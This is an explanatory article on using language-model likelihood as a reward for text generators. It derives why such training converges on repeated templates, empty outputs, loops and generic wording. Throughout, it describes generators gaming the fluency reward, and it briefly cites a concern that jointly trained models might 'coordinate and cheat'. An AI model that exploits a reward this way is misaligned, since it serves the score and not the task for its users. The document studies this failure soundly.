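# Language-model likelihood as a reward for generated text, and why it favours repeated phrase templates

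## Scoring text with a language model and rewarding the score

A fluency reward is computed from the probability that a language model gives to a piece of generated text. Since at least 2016, researchers have used such rewards to train systems that translate, summarise and simplify, on the reasoning that probable text is fluent. The reward requires no human judge or reference answer. A known problem is that generators trained with it can start repeating stock phrases. *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) describes a summariser that at one point wrote only sentences of the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filling the slots from the input article.

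### Probability, log-likelihood and perplexity

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The chain rule of probability turns these predictions into a probability for a whole text. For a text y of n tokens, with pₜ standing for the probability of token t given everything before it:

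p(y) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

*N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), gives an example using a model that predicts each word from the previous word alone. Current models use all the preceding text. The example model was built from 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant database in Berkeley, California. It gives "i want english food" a probability of 0.000031, which is the product of 0.25 for "i" as the opening word, 0.33 for "want" after "i", 0.0011 for "english" after "want", 0.5 for "food" after "english", and 0.68 for the sentence ending after "food".

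Products like this shrink fast, so programs add logarithms instead. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, here −1.39 − 1.11 − 6.81 − 0.69 − 0.39 = −10.39. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the text is more probable.

Long texts get lower log-likelihoods than short ones because almost every extra token adds another negative number. Perplexity corrects for this by taking the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, and it is lower for more predictable text. For five tokens with a total log-likelihood of −10.39, the average is 10.39 / 5, or 2.08, and the exponential of 2.08 is about 8. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a choice among eight equally likely tokens at each step.

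The same word-pair probabilities give scores for two more sentences:

| Sentence | Tokens, counting the end marker | Probability | Log-likelihood | Mean per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i want english food | 5 | 0.000031 | −10.39 | −2.08 | 8.0 |
| i want chinese food | 5 | 0.00019 | −8.57 | −1.71 | 5.6 |
| i want to eat chinese food | 7 | 0.00011 | −9.09 | −1.30 | 3.7 |

"i want chinese food" has a higher log-likelihood than "i want to eat chinese food". But the longer sentence has the better (lower) perplexity, largely because "to" is so likely after "want" (0.66) that it raises the average probability per word. Anyone who uses likelihood as a reward has to choose between these two orderings.

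Researchers normally use perplexity to compare language models on a fixed body of human writing, where lower perplexity means better prediction. A fluency reward instead keeps the model fixed and uses it to score different texts.

### Training a generator on a reward

The generator is the model being trained. It assigns each possible output y a probability π(y), usually given an input such as an article to summarise. A reward R(y) is a numerical measure of how good an output is. A fluency reward comes from a separate scoring model, which is usually frozen. Laban and colleagues froze theirs because models trained alongside the generator might "coordinate and cheat".

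Picking a token is a discrete choice, so no gradient runs from the reward back through the text to the generator. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round the problem by trial and error. The generator samples an output, the reward function scores it, and the update moves the generator's parameters in the direction

(R(y) − b) × ∇ log π(y)

Here ∇ log π(y) is the change that would make y more probable, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the generator's usual reward. Training makes outputs that score above the baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) trained a model to ask questions about a passage, using the running mean of past rewards as the baseline. Laban and colleagues used the reward for the summary the generator writes when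 it always picks the most probable next word.

Entropy measures how widely the generator spreads its probability. It equals −Σ π(y) log π(y), summed over all outputs y, and is zero when one output has all the probability. Yuan and colleagues included a term in their initial training to increase entropy, because text generators tend to fall back on common outputs.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), measures how far the generator's distribution lies from that of a reference model π₀, typically the generator as it was before reinforcement learning. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) sets out the objective that many current systems maximise:

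average reward − β × KL divergence

The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when β is zero, the objective "makes no reference to the base model" and reduces to plain REINFORCE.

Beam search generates text by building several outputs in parallel, one token at a time. After each step, it keeps only the K most probable partial texts. The result approximates the mode, the single most probable text.

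### Why designers wanted such a reward

Text generators are usually trained to copy a human-written reference text. Training raises the probability of each reference token given the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. Yuan and colleagues objected that a model trained this way never has to continue from its own mistakes, although in use it continues from its own output. Training on a single reference also gives no guidance about which of the other texts the model might write are valid and which are incoherent.

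Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that 73% of the words in Newsela's simplified sentences come from the originals. Newsela is a corpus of news articles that professional editors rewrote for children. In corpora drawn from Wikipedia, the figure is 83%. A sentence simplification model trained on these pairs learns to repeat its input with a few trivial changes.

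Many tasks have too few reference texts to imitate, or none. Hyun, Wang and colleagues cite the cost of paying editors to write summaries (*Generating Multiple-Length Summaries via Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization*, 2022). Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and Ifrim add that sentence compression is hard to specify to annotators, and that any set of references covers only some of the acceptable answers (*Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

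Without references, designers reward what they can measure, and content is easier to measure than style. Laban and colleagues blank out 15 keywords in an article, have a second model fill the blanks using the summary, and reward the summary for correct guesses. A list of keywords would do well on that test. They write that a generator trained on it alone "has no incentive to write in good English", since the blanks never include pronouns, articles or punctuation. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022) rewrote sentences to change their sentiment or formality. Relying on an earlier finding that measures of preserved content do not track human ratings of fluency, they concluded that fluency needed its own reward.

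Programs for shortening sentences were already searching for the version with the best language-model score in the 2000s, as Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues recount. By November 2016, Xia, He and colleagues (2016) had used the score as a reward in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*. Because parallel sentence pairs are expensive, they trained two translators largely on separate English and French texts. One model translates an English sentence into French. Its reward combines the log-likelihood of the translation under a French language model with the log-probability that the other translator recovers the English original. The French language model is not given the English sentence, so its score reflects only how natural the French is. This score had a weight of only 0.005, against 0.995 for recovery. Xia and colleagues also took their candidate translations from beam search, because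 random samples were noisy and sometimes made no sense. The reward was therefore applied only to sentences that were already probable under the translator.

In the same month, *Sequence Tutor* (2016) proposed a related reward that includes token probabilities from a frozen copy of the pretrained generator. Zhang and Lapata used the fluency reward for text simplification in March 2017. Yuan and colleagues used it for question generation later that year, and noted that Zhang and Lapata had proposed the same thing at the same time. The reward has stayed in use longer than the small recurrent networks of that period. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), for example, uses negative perplexity under Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to steer a text generator as it writes.

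### The formulas side by side

S is the log-likelihood of a text, M = S/n is its mean per token, and PPL = exp(−M) is its perplexity. Most fluency rewards are functions of M, but a few work differently. In *A Hierarchical Reinforced Sequence Operation Method for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2019) edit a sentence one word at a time and reward the raw probability of the new word given the other words, averaged over a forward and a backward language model. Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues use the average logit from a masked language model, which learns to fill in blanks from the context on both sides. A logit is the raw number from which the model computes a token's probability. They argue that a masked model suits finished sentences better than a left-to-right one. *Keep it Simple* (2021), on simplifying whole paragraphs, compares the output's M with that of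 the original paragraph.

| Reward | Formula | Used by | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-likelihood | S | Xia and colleagues | Falls as text gets longer |
| Mean log-likelihood, relative to the source | 1 − (M of source − M)/λ, kept between 0 and 1 | *Keep it Simple* | Averaged out |
| Negative perplexity | −exp(−M) | Yuan and colleagues | Averaged out |
| Inverse perplexity | exp(M) | Zhang and Lapata | Averaged out |
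| Exponential of negative perplexity | exp(−PPL/σ) | Hyun and colleagues | Averaged out |
| Rescaled log-likelihood | 1 − (L − low)/(high − low), where L is −S or −M | Laban and colleagues | Depends on whether L is a sum or a mean |
| Per-token probability | pₜ, paid token by token | Upadhyay and colleagues | None, unless summed |
| Raw probability of one word | p(new word given the others) | Wu and colleagues | None |
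| Masked-model score | Mean logit per token | Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues | Averaged out |

A generator rewarded with the plain sum S can gain by stopping early. Summing per-token probabilities would instead favour longer text, because each token adds a positive amount. Upadhyay and colleagues avoid this by crediting each token only with its own reward, not with those of later tokens. Averaging removes the mechanical effect of length, but a generator can still raise M by padding its text with tokens that are easy to predict, as the restaurant sentences show.

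Negative perplexity, inverse perplexity and M rank any two texts the same way, but they affect training differently. REINFORCE maximises the average reward, so the size of each gain matters. Halving the perplexity always adds 0.69 to M. With negative perplexity, going from 200 to 100 adds 100 to the reward and going from 4 to 2 adds 2, so training mostly pushes the model to improve bad sentences. With inverse perplexity, the same two steps add 0.005 and 0.25, so the push is strongest on text that is already very predictable.

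*Keep it Simple* has the only formula in the table with a deliberate ceiling. With λ set to 1.3, the reward is zero once the output's perplexity reaches about 3.7 times that of the original paragraph, and it stops rising when the two are equal. Writing something more predictable than the source earns nothing extra. The rescaled score of Laban and colleagues usually lands between 0 and 1 as well, but its formula has no cut-off at 1. (They call the quantity they rescale a log-probability. The formula rewards fluent text only if it is a negative one.)

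In practice, fluency has usually been one term in a weighted sum. Laban and colleagues gave coverage five times the weight of fluency, while Zhang and Lapata weighted simplicity at 1, fluency at 0.5 and closeness in meaning at 0.25. Neither objective includes a KL penalty, so only the other rewards and any tendencies left from the generator's earlier training limit how far it optimises for likelihood.

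### The assumption underneath

Hyun and colleagues state the premise as "Low PPL indicates high fluency." It is easy to defend when two texts have the same content. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a language model assigns a higher probability to "There are" than to the misspelt "Their are", and to an ordinary sentence than to the same words in scrambled order.

Likelihood is a weaker measure of writing quality when the texts differ in content. In the restaurant model, "i want chinese food" is six times as probable as "i want english food" because people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often, though both sentences are equally well formed. A likelihood score reflects both how well a text is written and how common its subject is, without separating the two.

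*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) notes that perplexity remains a common automatic measure of text quality, despite the established objections that repetitive text can score well and that punctuation and length affect the score. In a small illustration from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the language model OLMo2-13B was used to score a handful of continuations. It assigned the lowest perplexities to one made up of repetitions and one in very plain words and syntax, and the highest to a well-formed text that used "carrot" to describe a sound.

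A few examples prove little about a likelihood score, which can misjudge some texts and still be useful for comparing drafts. Training requires a more reliable score because the generator samples thousands of outputs and each update shifts probability towards the higher-scoring ones. The assumption that higher likelihood means better writing therefore has to hold even among texts more predictable than almost anything people write.

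## What training converges to when the reward is log-likelihood

The derivations below use the log-likelihood under a fixed scoring model p as the reward, R(y) = log p(y). They assume that the generator can represent any distribution over texts and that training reaches the optimum. With the reward alone, the optimal generator always produces the single most probable text under p. With an entropy bonus or a KL penalty towards p, its output distribution is proportional to p raised to some power, and the power determines how much of the output consists of the most probable texts.

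### The reward alone

Training maximises the average reward of the generator's outputs:

J(π) = Σ π(y) log p(y)

The expected reward is an average of log-likelihoods, weighted by the generator's probabilities. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry, and it equals that entry only when all the weight is on it. The best generator therefore writes the mode of p, the most probable text, every time. If several texts tie for the highest probability, any mixture of them is equally good.

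Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the same point about rewards in general and call the result distribution collapse. They distinguish it from poor exploration and a badly chosen reward, because a generator would still converge to the highest-scoring text if it had tried every possible text or if its reward matched human preferences perfectly. They concede that a user may want only the single best output in translation or summarisation. But they argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most probable output is often poor, for reasons the next section covers.

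Replacing log p(y) with the raw probability, or with any other increasing function of it, does not change this optimum. Averaging log p(y) over tokens can change it. If the three restaurant sentences were the only options, a generator trained on the sum S would always write "i want chinese food", while one trained on the mean M, negative perplexity or inverse perplexity would always write "i want to eat chinese food".

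### Adding an entropy bonus

With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) log p(y) + τ H(π)

where H(π) is the generator's entropy. Writing the entropy out in full and taking out −τ gives

J(π) = −τ Σ π(y) [log π(y) − (1/τ) log p(y)]

The last term in the bracket is the logarithm of p(y)^(1/τ). These powers do not usually add up to 1, so divide them by their sum Z to get a proper distribution, q(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Z. The objective is then

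J(π) = −τ KL(π‖q) + τ log Z

where KL(π‖q) is the KL divergence of π from q. The generator has no influence on τ log Z. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and q are identical, so q is the one best generator. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same argument to prove that the optimum is unique for any reward with a KL penalty.

At τ = 1, the optimum is p itself. When τ is below 1, the exponent 1/τ is greater than 1, so the optimum favours probable texts more strongly than p does. As τ approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the mode. When τ is above 1, the optimum is flatter than p. The proof also requires Z to be finite, as *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) states explicitly. This condition can fail when τ is above 1 and texts can be any length, because flattening raises the tiny probabilities of infinitely many long texts,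 and their sum may then be infinite.

### Adding a KL penalty towards the scoring model

Expanding the definition of KL divergence gives an identity, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma:

−KL(π‖p) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log p(y)

The right-hand side is a log-likelihood reward plus an entropy bonus of equal weight. A generator trained on both terms learns to match the language model p, but without the entropy bonus it learns to write only the text that p scores highest.

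By the same identity, a KL penalty towards p contains a fluency reward of its own. Adding the penalty, with weight β, to a log-likelihood reward gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) log p(y) − β KL(π‖p) = (1 + β) Σ π(y) log p(y) + β H(π)

Dividing the objective by 1 + β leaves a log-likelihood reward with an entropy bonus of weight β/(1 + β), so the optimum is proportional to p(y)^(1 + 1/β). The power is above 1 for every β, so even a strong penalty leaves the generator more concentrated than p. The optimum approaches p only as β goes to infinity. Adding an entropy bonus of weight 1 to the undivided objective would make the optimum exactly p for every β.

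Korbak and colleagues interpret KL-penalised training as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, exp(R(y)/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. With a fluency reward, p supplies both the prior and the evidence, so the update uses the same information more than once. At β = 1 the posterior is proportional to p(y)², the probability that two independent draws from p are both y, so drawing pairs of texts and keeping only the matching pairs would produce the same distribution. For β = 1/3, four draws would have to match.

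Ordinary language-model training also maximises likelihood, but there the text is fixed and the model changes. It maximises Σ h(y) log π(y), where h is the distribution of the training text, and its optimum is π = h. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(h‖π). This divergence penalises a model for missing anything the data contain, whereas a fluency reward has no penalty for omissions.

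### One template against 990 specific texts

Suppose p gives one template a probability of 0.01 and gives each of 990 specific texts 0.001. The template is ten times as probable as any single rival, yet 99 samples in 100 are specific texts. At power k, the template's share is

0.01^k / (0.01^k + 990 × 0.001^k) = 10^k / (10^k + 990)

The last column of the table below gives the exponential of the entropy, which is the number of equally likely texts that would have the same entropy.

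| KL weight β | Power | Odds of the template against one specific text | Template's share | Effective number of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | 10 to 1 | 1% | 977 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 to 1 | 9% | 714 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 50% | 62 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 10,000 to 1 | 91% | 2.5 |
| 0 (reward alone) | No limit | No limit | 100% | 1 |

The specific texts together hold 99% of the probability, but the reward scores each text separately, so their combined probability does not raise the reward for any of them. The template becomes more likely than all of them combined once 10^k exceeds their number, which happens here at a power k of about 3. With ten times as many specific texts at the same odds, it would happen at about 4.

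The probabilities of real texts can differ by far more than a factor of ten. If two 50-token texts have perplexities of 4 and 8, the first is 2^50, or about 10^15, times as probable as the second.

### Other reference models, task rewards and averages

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimum for any reward R, with a KL penalty of weight β towards a reference model π₀ and an entropy bonus of weight τ. It is proportional to

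π₀(y)^(β/(β + τ)) × exp(R(y)/(β + τ))

For fluency rewards, the relevant cases are R(y) = log p(y) and sums that include log p(y). In the table, T is a task reward, w is the weight on fluency and n is the number of tokens.

| Reward | Regulariser | Optimum proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| log p | Entropy bonus τ | p^(1/τ) |
| log p | KL penalty β towards p | p^(1 + 1/β) |
| log p | Both of these | p^((1 + β)/(τ + β)) |
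| log p | KL penalty β towards π₀ | π₀ × p^(1/β) |
| T + w log p | KL penalty β towards p | p^(1 + w/β) × exp(T/β) |
| Mean log-likelihood, (log p)/n | KL penalty β towards p | p^(1 + 1/(βn)) |

When the reference model π₀ differs from the scoring model p, a text with zero probability under π₀ stays at zero, but one that is merely unlikely under π₀ can still become the most probable output. Suppose a template is a thousand times less probable than some specific text under π₀, but ten times more probable under p. After training, the two are equally probable at β = 1/3, and with any weaker penalty the template is more probable. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of crossover on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. Two good outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the one with the lower reward was more probable under the reference model. The formula predicted that the higher-reward output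 would become the more probable of the two when β fell below about 0.13, and in training this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

When a task reward only marks outputs as right or wrong, the right ones keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, at every β. Adding a fluency reward with weight w shifts probability towards the right outputs that were already more probable. If a template is ten times as probable under p as an equally accurate summary, its odds relative to that summary rise from 10 to 10^(1 + w/β). Fluency can also outweigh accuracy. With no regulariser and w = 0.5, being ten times as probable offsets a loss of 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15 points, of task reward.

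Rewarding mean log-likelihood instead of the total divides the reward by the number of tokens n, which has the same effect on texts of that length as multiplying β by n. At β = 0.1, the trained model weights texts of 10 tokens by p² and texts of 100 tokens by only p^1.1. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) finds the same dependence on length when a generator is rewarded with its own mean log-likelihood, which a later section covers. At any length, a text's weight is p times a factor that depends only on its perplexity, and halving the perplexity multiplies that factor by 2^(1/β).

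Averaging the log-likelihood over a text's n tokens also shrinks the reward relative to the entropy bonus. With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, the optimum is proportional to p^(1/(τn)), so τ = 1 no longer recovers p. For texts of 50 tokens, recovering p would take τ = 1/50. At τ = 1, the optimum over such texts is proportional to p^(1/50), which is so flat that most of its samples would be close to random strings.

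### Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. Reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty. Generative distributional control, which minimises a KL divergence to a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, performs about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. They conclude that the penalised method works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* makes the stronger claim that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution", because the optimum gives every output some probability if the reference model does.

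GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same optimum and arrive at a much gloomier conclusion. They look at the odds between two outputs:

log [π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = log [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

If two outputs are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, the higher-reward output ends up e^100 times as likely as the other, or more than 10^43 times. The lower-reward output still has a positive probability, but in practice it will never be sampled.

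The mathematics in the two papers agrees, but the papers differ in what they compare and what they count as collapse. Korbak and colleagues compare training with and without the penalty. The penalty always rules out an optimum that puts all probability on the top-scoring text, provided the reference model gives other texts some probability. GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether every high-reward output ends up with a high probability, which depends on the size of the reward gaps relative to β. In the template example at β = 1/3, all 990 specific texts keep some probability, but 91% of the output is still the template.

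GX-Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument for fluency rewards. The penalty preserves diversity only if β is large compared with the differences in reward, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings. Log-likelihood differences between whole texts are large. The two 50-token texts above differ by about 35, so even β = 1, a thousand times the common setting, raises the odds in favour of the likelier text from 10^15 to 10^30. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse to the average-reward objective itself, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. According to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), the reward term comes to dominate the gradient as β shrinks, which reduces diversity.

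Using the forward divergence, KL(π₀‖π), as the penalty does not prevent the output from concentrating on a template, although some designers choose it expecting to preserve more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under this penalty is βπ₀(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the template example with p as the reference, the template makes up 57% of the output at β = 1, compared with 9% under the usual penalty, and 86% at β = 1/3, compared with 91%.

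Their own remedy changes the reward. Every output above a quality threshold receives

R(z) + β [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

where z is a good output that the reference model finds probable. The less probable a good output is under π₀, the more reward it gets, and at the optimum all the good outputs are equally likely. Among good outputs, this works in the opposite direction to a fluency reward. They tried it on Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, and counted the distinct kinds of answer among ten responses to each creative prompt. Standard training averaged 3.88. The modified reward averaged 4.14 with the usual KL penalty and 4.62 with the forward one. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the larger gain stands out from the noise.

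### What the optimum leaves out

Training usually stops well before the optimum. He and colleagues point out that each update moves the generator only part of the way. In a simple model of early stopping, the log-probability of each text rises at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. The log-odds between two texts then change at a constant rate, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives for idealised learning. After training time s, the generator's distribution is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(sR(y)), which is the KL-penalised optimum for β = 1/s. If the generator starts as a copy of p and trains on log p, its distribution becomes proportional to p^(1 + s). In the template example, the template makes up 9% of its output at s = 1 and 91% at s = 3.

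Early stopping therefore acts much like a KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a set threshold. He et al. found that a penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps when they rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. This small effect is consistent with the formula, which lets the odds of a rewarded answer rise by a factor of e^200 at that β when the reward is 0 or 1.

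Exploration also affects which text the generator collapses onto, because the generator learns only from texts that it samples. A template with a probability of 0.01 appears in nearly half of all batches of 64, so the generator samples it early in training. The mode over long texts can be far too improbable to appear even once. In that case, training would concentrate on some high-scoring text that the generator already writes occasionally. Even perfect exploration would not prevent collapse, as Korbak and colleagues point out.

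Limited sampling can also make a model collapse onto one answer when the optimum does not. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. The optimum keeps the original model's odds between the two, whatever the value of β. Yet all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured. The optimum does not explain why some runs settled on 2, or why runs completely lost an answer that the original model still gave. A likely cause is chance, because an answer that happens to come up more often early in training gets more reinforcement and then comes up even more often.

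Finally, a neural network cannot represent every distribution, so it may be unable to reach the exact optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that the standard objective then causes mode collapse, because it favours concentrating on high-scoring outputs over covering the whole target distribution. The network also uses the same parameters for every text, whereas the derivations treat each text as a separate option. An update that makes "X talks with Y about the Z" more likely for one article can therefore make the same wording more likely for others, including articles it has not yet seen in training.

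## Which texts a language model scores highest

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result on every flip. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less probable, but about 10^28 sequences have 60 heads and only one has 100. About 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads. The most probable sequence has a probability of only 7 × 10^−23, so it will almost certainly never occur.

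Information theory calls the runs that people do see "typical", meaning that their average log-probability per flip is close to the coin's long-run average. For this coin, that average is −0.67, which gives a perplexity of 1.96. The all-heads sequence scores higher, with an average of −0.51 and a perplexity of 1.67. A fluency reward based on a perfect model of this coin would therefore train a generator to write only heads.

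Ordinary good writing includes words that tell the reader something new, and these lower the likelihood of a text more than predictable words do. A token's information content is its negative log-probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of 0.05 carries about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 0.9 carries about 0.1.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured how much human writing differs from the most probable text. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. They compared these with what people had written. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. A text counts as a loop if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

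| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Texts that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Random sampling from the model | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.9% |

Human text has about eight times the perplexity of the text that the two search methods find. People rarely write many highly predictable words in a row before using a less probable, more informative one. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is intrinsic to language because, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, speakers avoid stating the obvious.

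### Summed scores favour short text

Beam search only approximates the mode, the output a model scores highest. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find the true mode of a translation model. Each extra token can only lower the summed log-likelihood, so the search can abandon any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one found so far. The top-scoring German translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

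Beam search with 10 partial texts never returned an empty translation, and it scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Exact search scored 2.1. Beam search's output was usable largely because it missed the translation the model scored highest for 57.7% of the sentences.

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) searched for a Chinese–English model's most probable translation of a headline about a bombing that killed four people at a tourist site in Thailand. The most probable translation overall was empty. They then searched for the most probable translation at each of several lengths. The perplexities below are calculated from their log-likelihoods.

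| Translation | Tokens, counting the end marker | Log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | −7.91 | 2,724 |
| Four people died | 4 | −9.22 | 10.0 |
| Four people were killed. | 6 | −9.77 | 5.1 |
| In Thailand, four people died. | 8 | −10.37 | 3.7 |
| A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 10 | −10.63 | 2.9 |
| The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 12 | −9.60 | 2.2 |

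The model would produce the empty translation only about once in 2,700 samples, but it is still the most probable single output because the other samples are spread over a great many different sentences. It therefore ranks first when outputs are scored by the sum of their token log-probabilities, but last when they are scored by the mean.

Setting a minimum length does not remove the bias towards short outputs. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were only slightly longer than that. Dividing the score by length worked better. On about half the test set, exact search for the best mean score produced translations of roughly the right length and a BLEU score of 36.4, against 37.0 for beam search on summed scores. The gap is small, but translation is a favourable case because the source sentence determines most of what the output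 should contain. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that averaging does not correct the model's underlying fault.

### Mean scores favour loops

Adding predictable tokens can raise a text's mean score, as in the restaurant sentences, and the most predictable addition is often a repeat of something already in the text. Suppose an 8-token phrase has a negative log-likelihood of 3 nats per token the first time it appears and 0.1 nats per token in each of five repeats. The total is 24 + 4 = 28 nats over 48 tokens, or 0.58 per token. The perplexity falls from 20 for the phrase alone to 1.8 with the repeats. Zhang and Lapata's inverse-perplexity reward would rise from 0.05 to 0.56, out of a maximum of 1.

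The summed score doesn't reward repetition, because the repeats lower it from −24 to −28. But if the text has to reach 48 tokens, repeating the phrase also gives a higher sum than writing new text, because 40 new tokens at 3 nats each would lower the sum by 120 nats, while the repeats lower it by 4.

Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, including random ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and gave the model each one repeated 100 times in a row. At the second occurrence, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than at the first, even in the random strings. The probabilities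 kept rising with further repeats and then levelled off.

When sentences were repeated, those that started out more probable rose in probability faster and reached higher levels. A generator that has learned to write predictable sentences can therefore raise its reward more by repeating them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to copy, so that after "I love oranges. I love" it can take the next word from the earlier sentence. In human text, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

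Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, added repeats to 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles and scored the results with GPT-2 Large. Repeating the last ten tokens 12 times cut the average perplexity from 412 to 4.8, but a few passages with enormous perplexities inflate the first figure. The share of passages whose perplexity rose is more informative. Duplicating only the final token raised perplexity in 70% of passages, as a good measure of quality should. One extra copy of the last ten tokens raised it in only 2%, and three copies raised it in none.

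Beam search can produce repetitive text or no text from the same prompt, depending on how many partial texts it keeps. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large an opening about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With 32 partial texts, the model began a sentence about a study and then repeated the name of a Mexican university until it reached the length limit. With 64 or more, it wrote nothing, because the wider search found that ending the text immediately had a higher summed score than any continuation in the search.

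### Both scores favour common words

Even without loops or early stopping, leaving out specifics can raise a text's score. Suppose a scientist's name and affiliation have a negative log-probability of 15 nats, and "a researcher" has one of 5. Using the name makes the text e^10, or about 22,000, times less probable and raises the perplexity of a 30-token sentence by about 40%. Nothing in the score offsets this penalty, however useful the name is to the reader.

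Holtzman and colleagues compare continuations of a news report about whales stranded on the coast of Western Australia. The human-written continuation names a veterinary researcher, their university and the conference where they spoke. Beam search produced the claim that the number of stranded whales had increased by more than 50 per cent in the past year, then repeated it in slightly different words.

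In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested how far common wording alone can raise a score. They collected the most frequent four-token sequences in a set of Wikipedia articles and strung them together at random into meaningless texts of 256 tokens. GPT-2 Large gave real paragraphs an average perplexity of 25.6, where lower perplexity means higher likelihood. The perplexity was 4.5 for texts built from the ten most frequent sequences, 11.6 for the top 50 and 18.2 for the top 100.

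Repetition explains some of this. A text has room for 64 sequences, so with only ten to choose from, each appears about six times. But with 100 to choose from, most appear once or not at all, and the nonsense still scores better than the Wikipedia paragraphs. This is because the model can predict the last three tokens of each sequence from the token or two before. Their high probabilities more than offset the usually low probability of the first token, and the mean score has no separate term for whether the sequences make sense together.

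A masked language model was less vulnerable. It scored the nonsense built from the top 10 and top 50 sequences higher than real text, but not the nonsense built from the top 100. The same method also failed on metrics for translation and summarisation, probably because those metrics compare the output with a source or reference text.

### Human ratings rise and then fall

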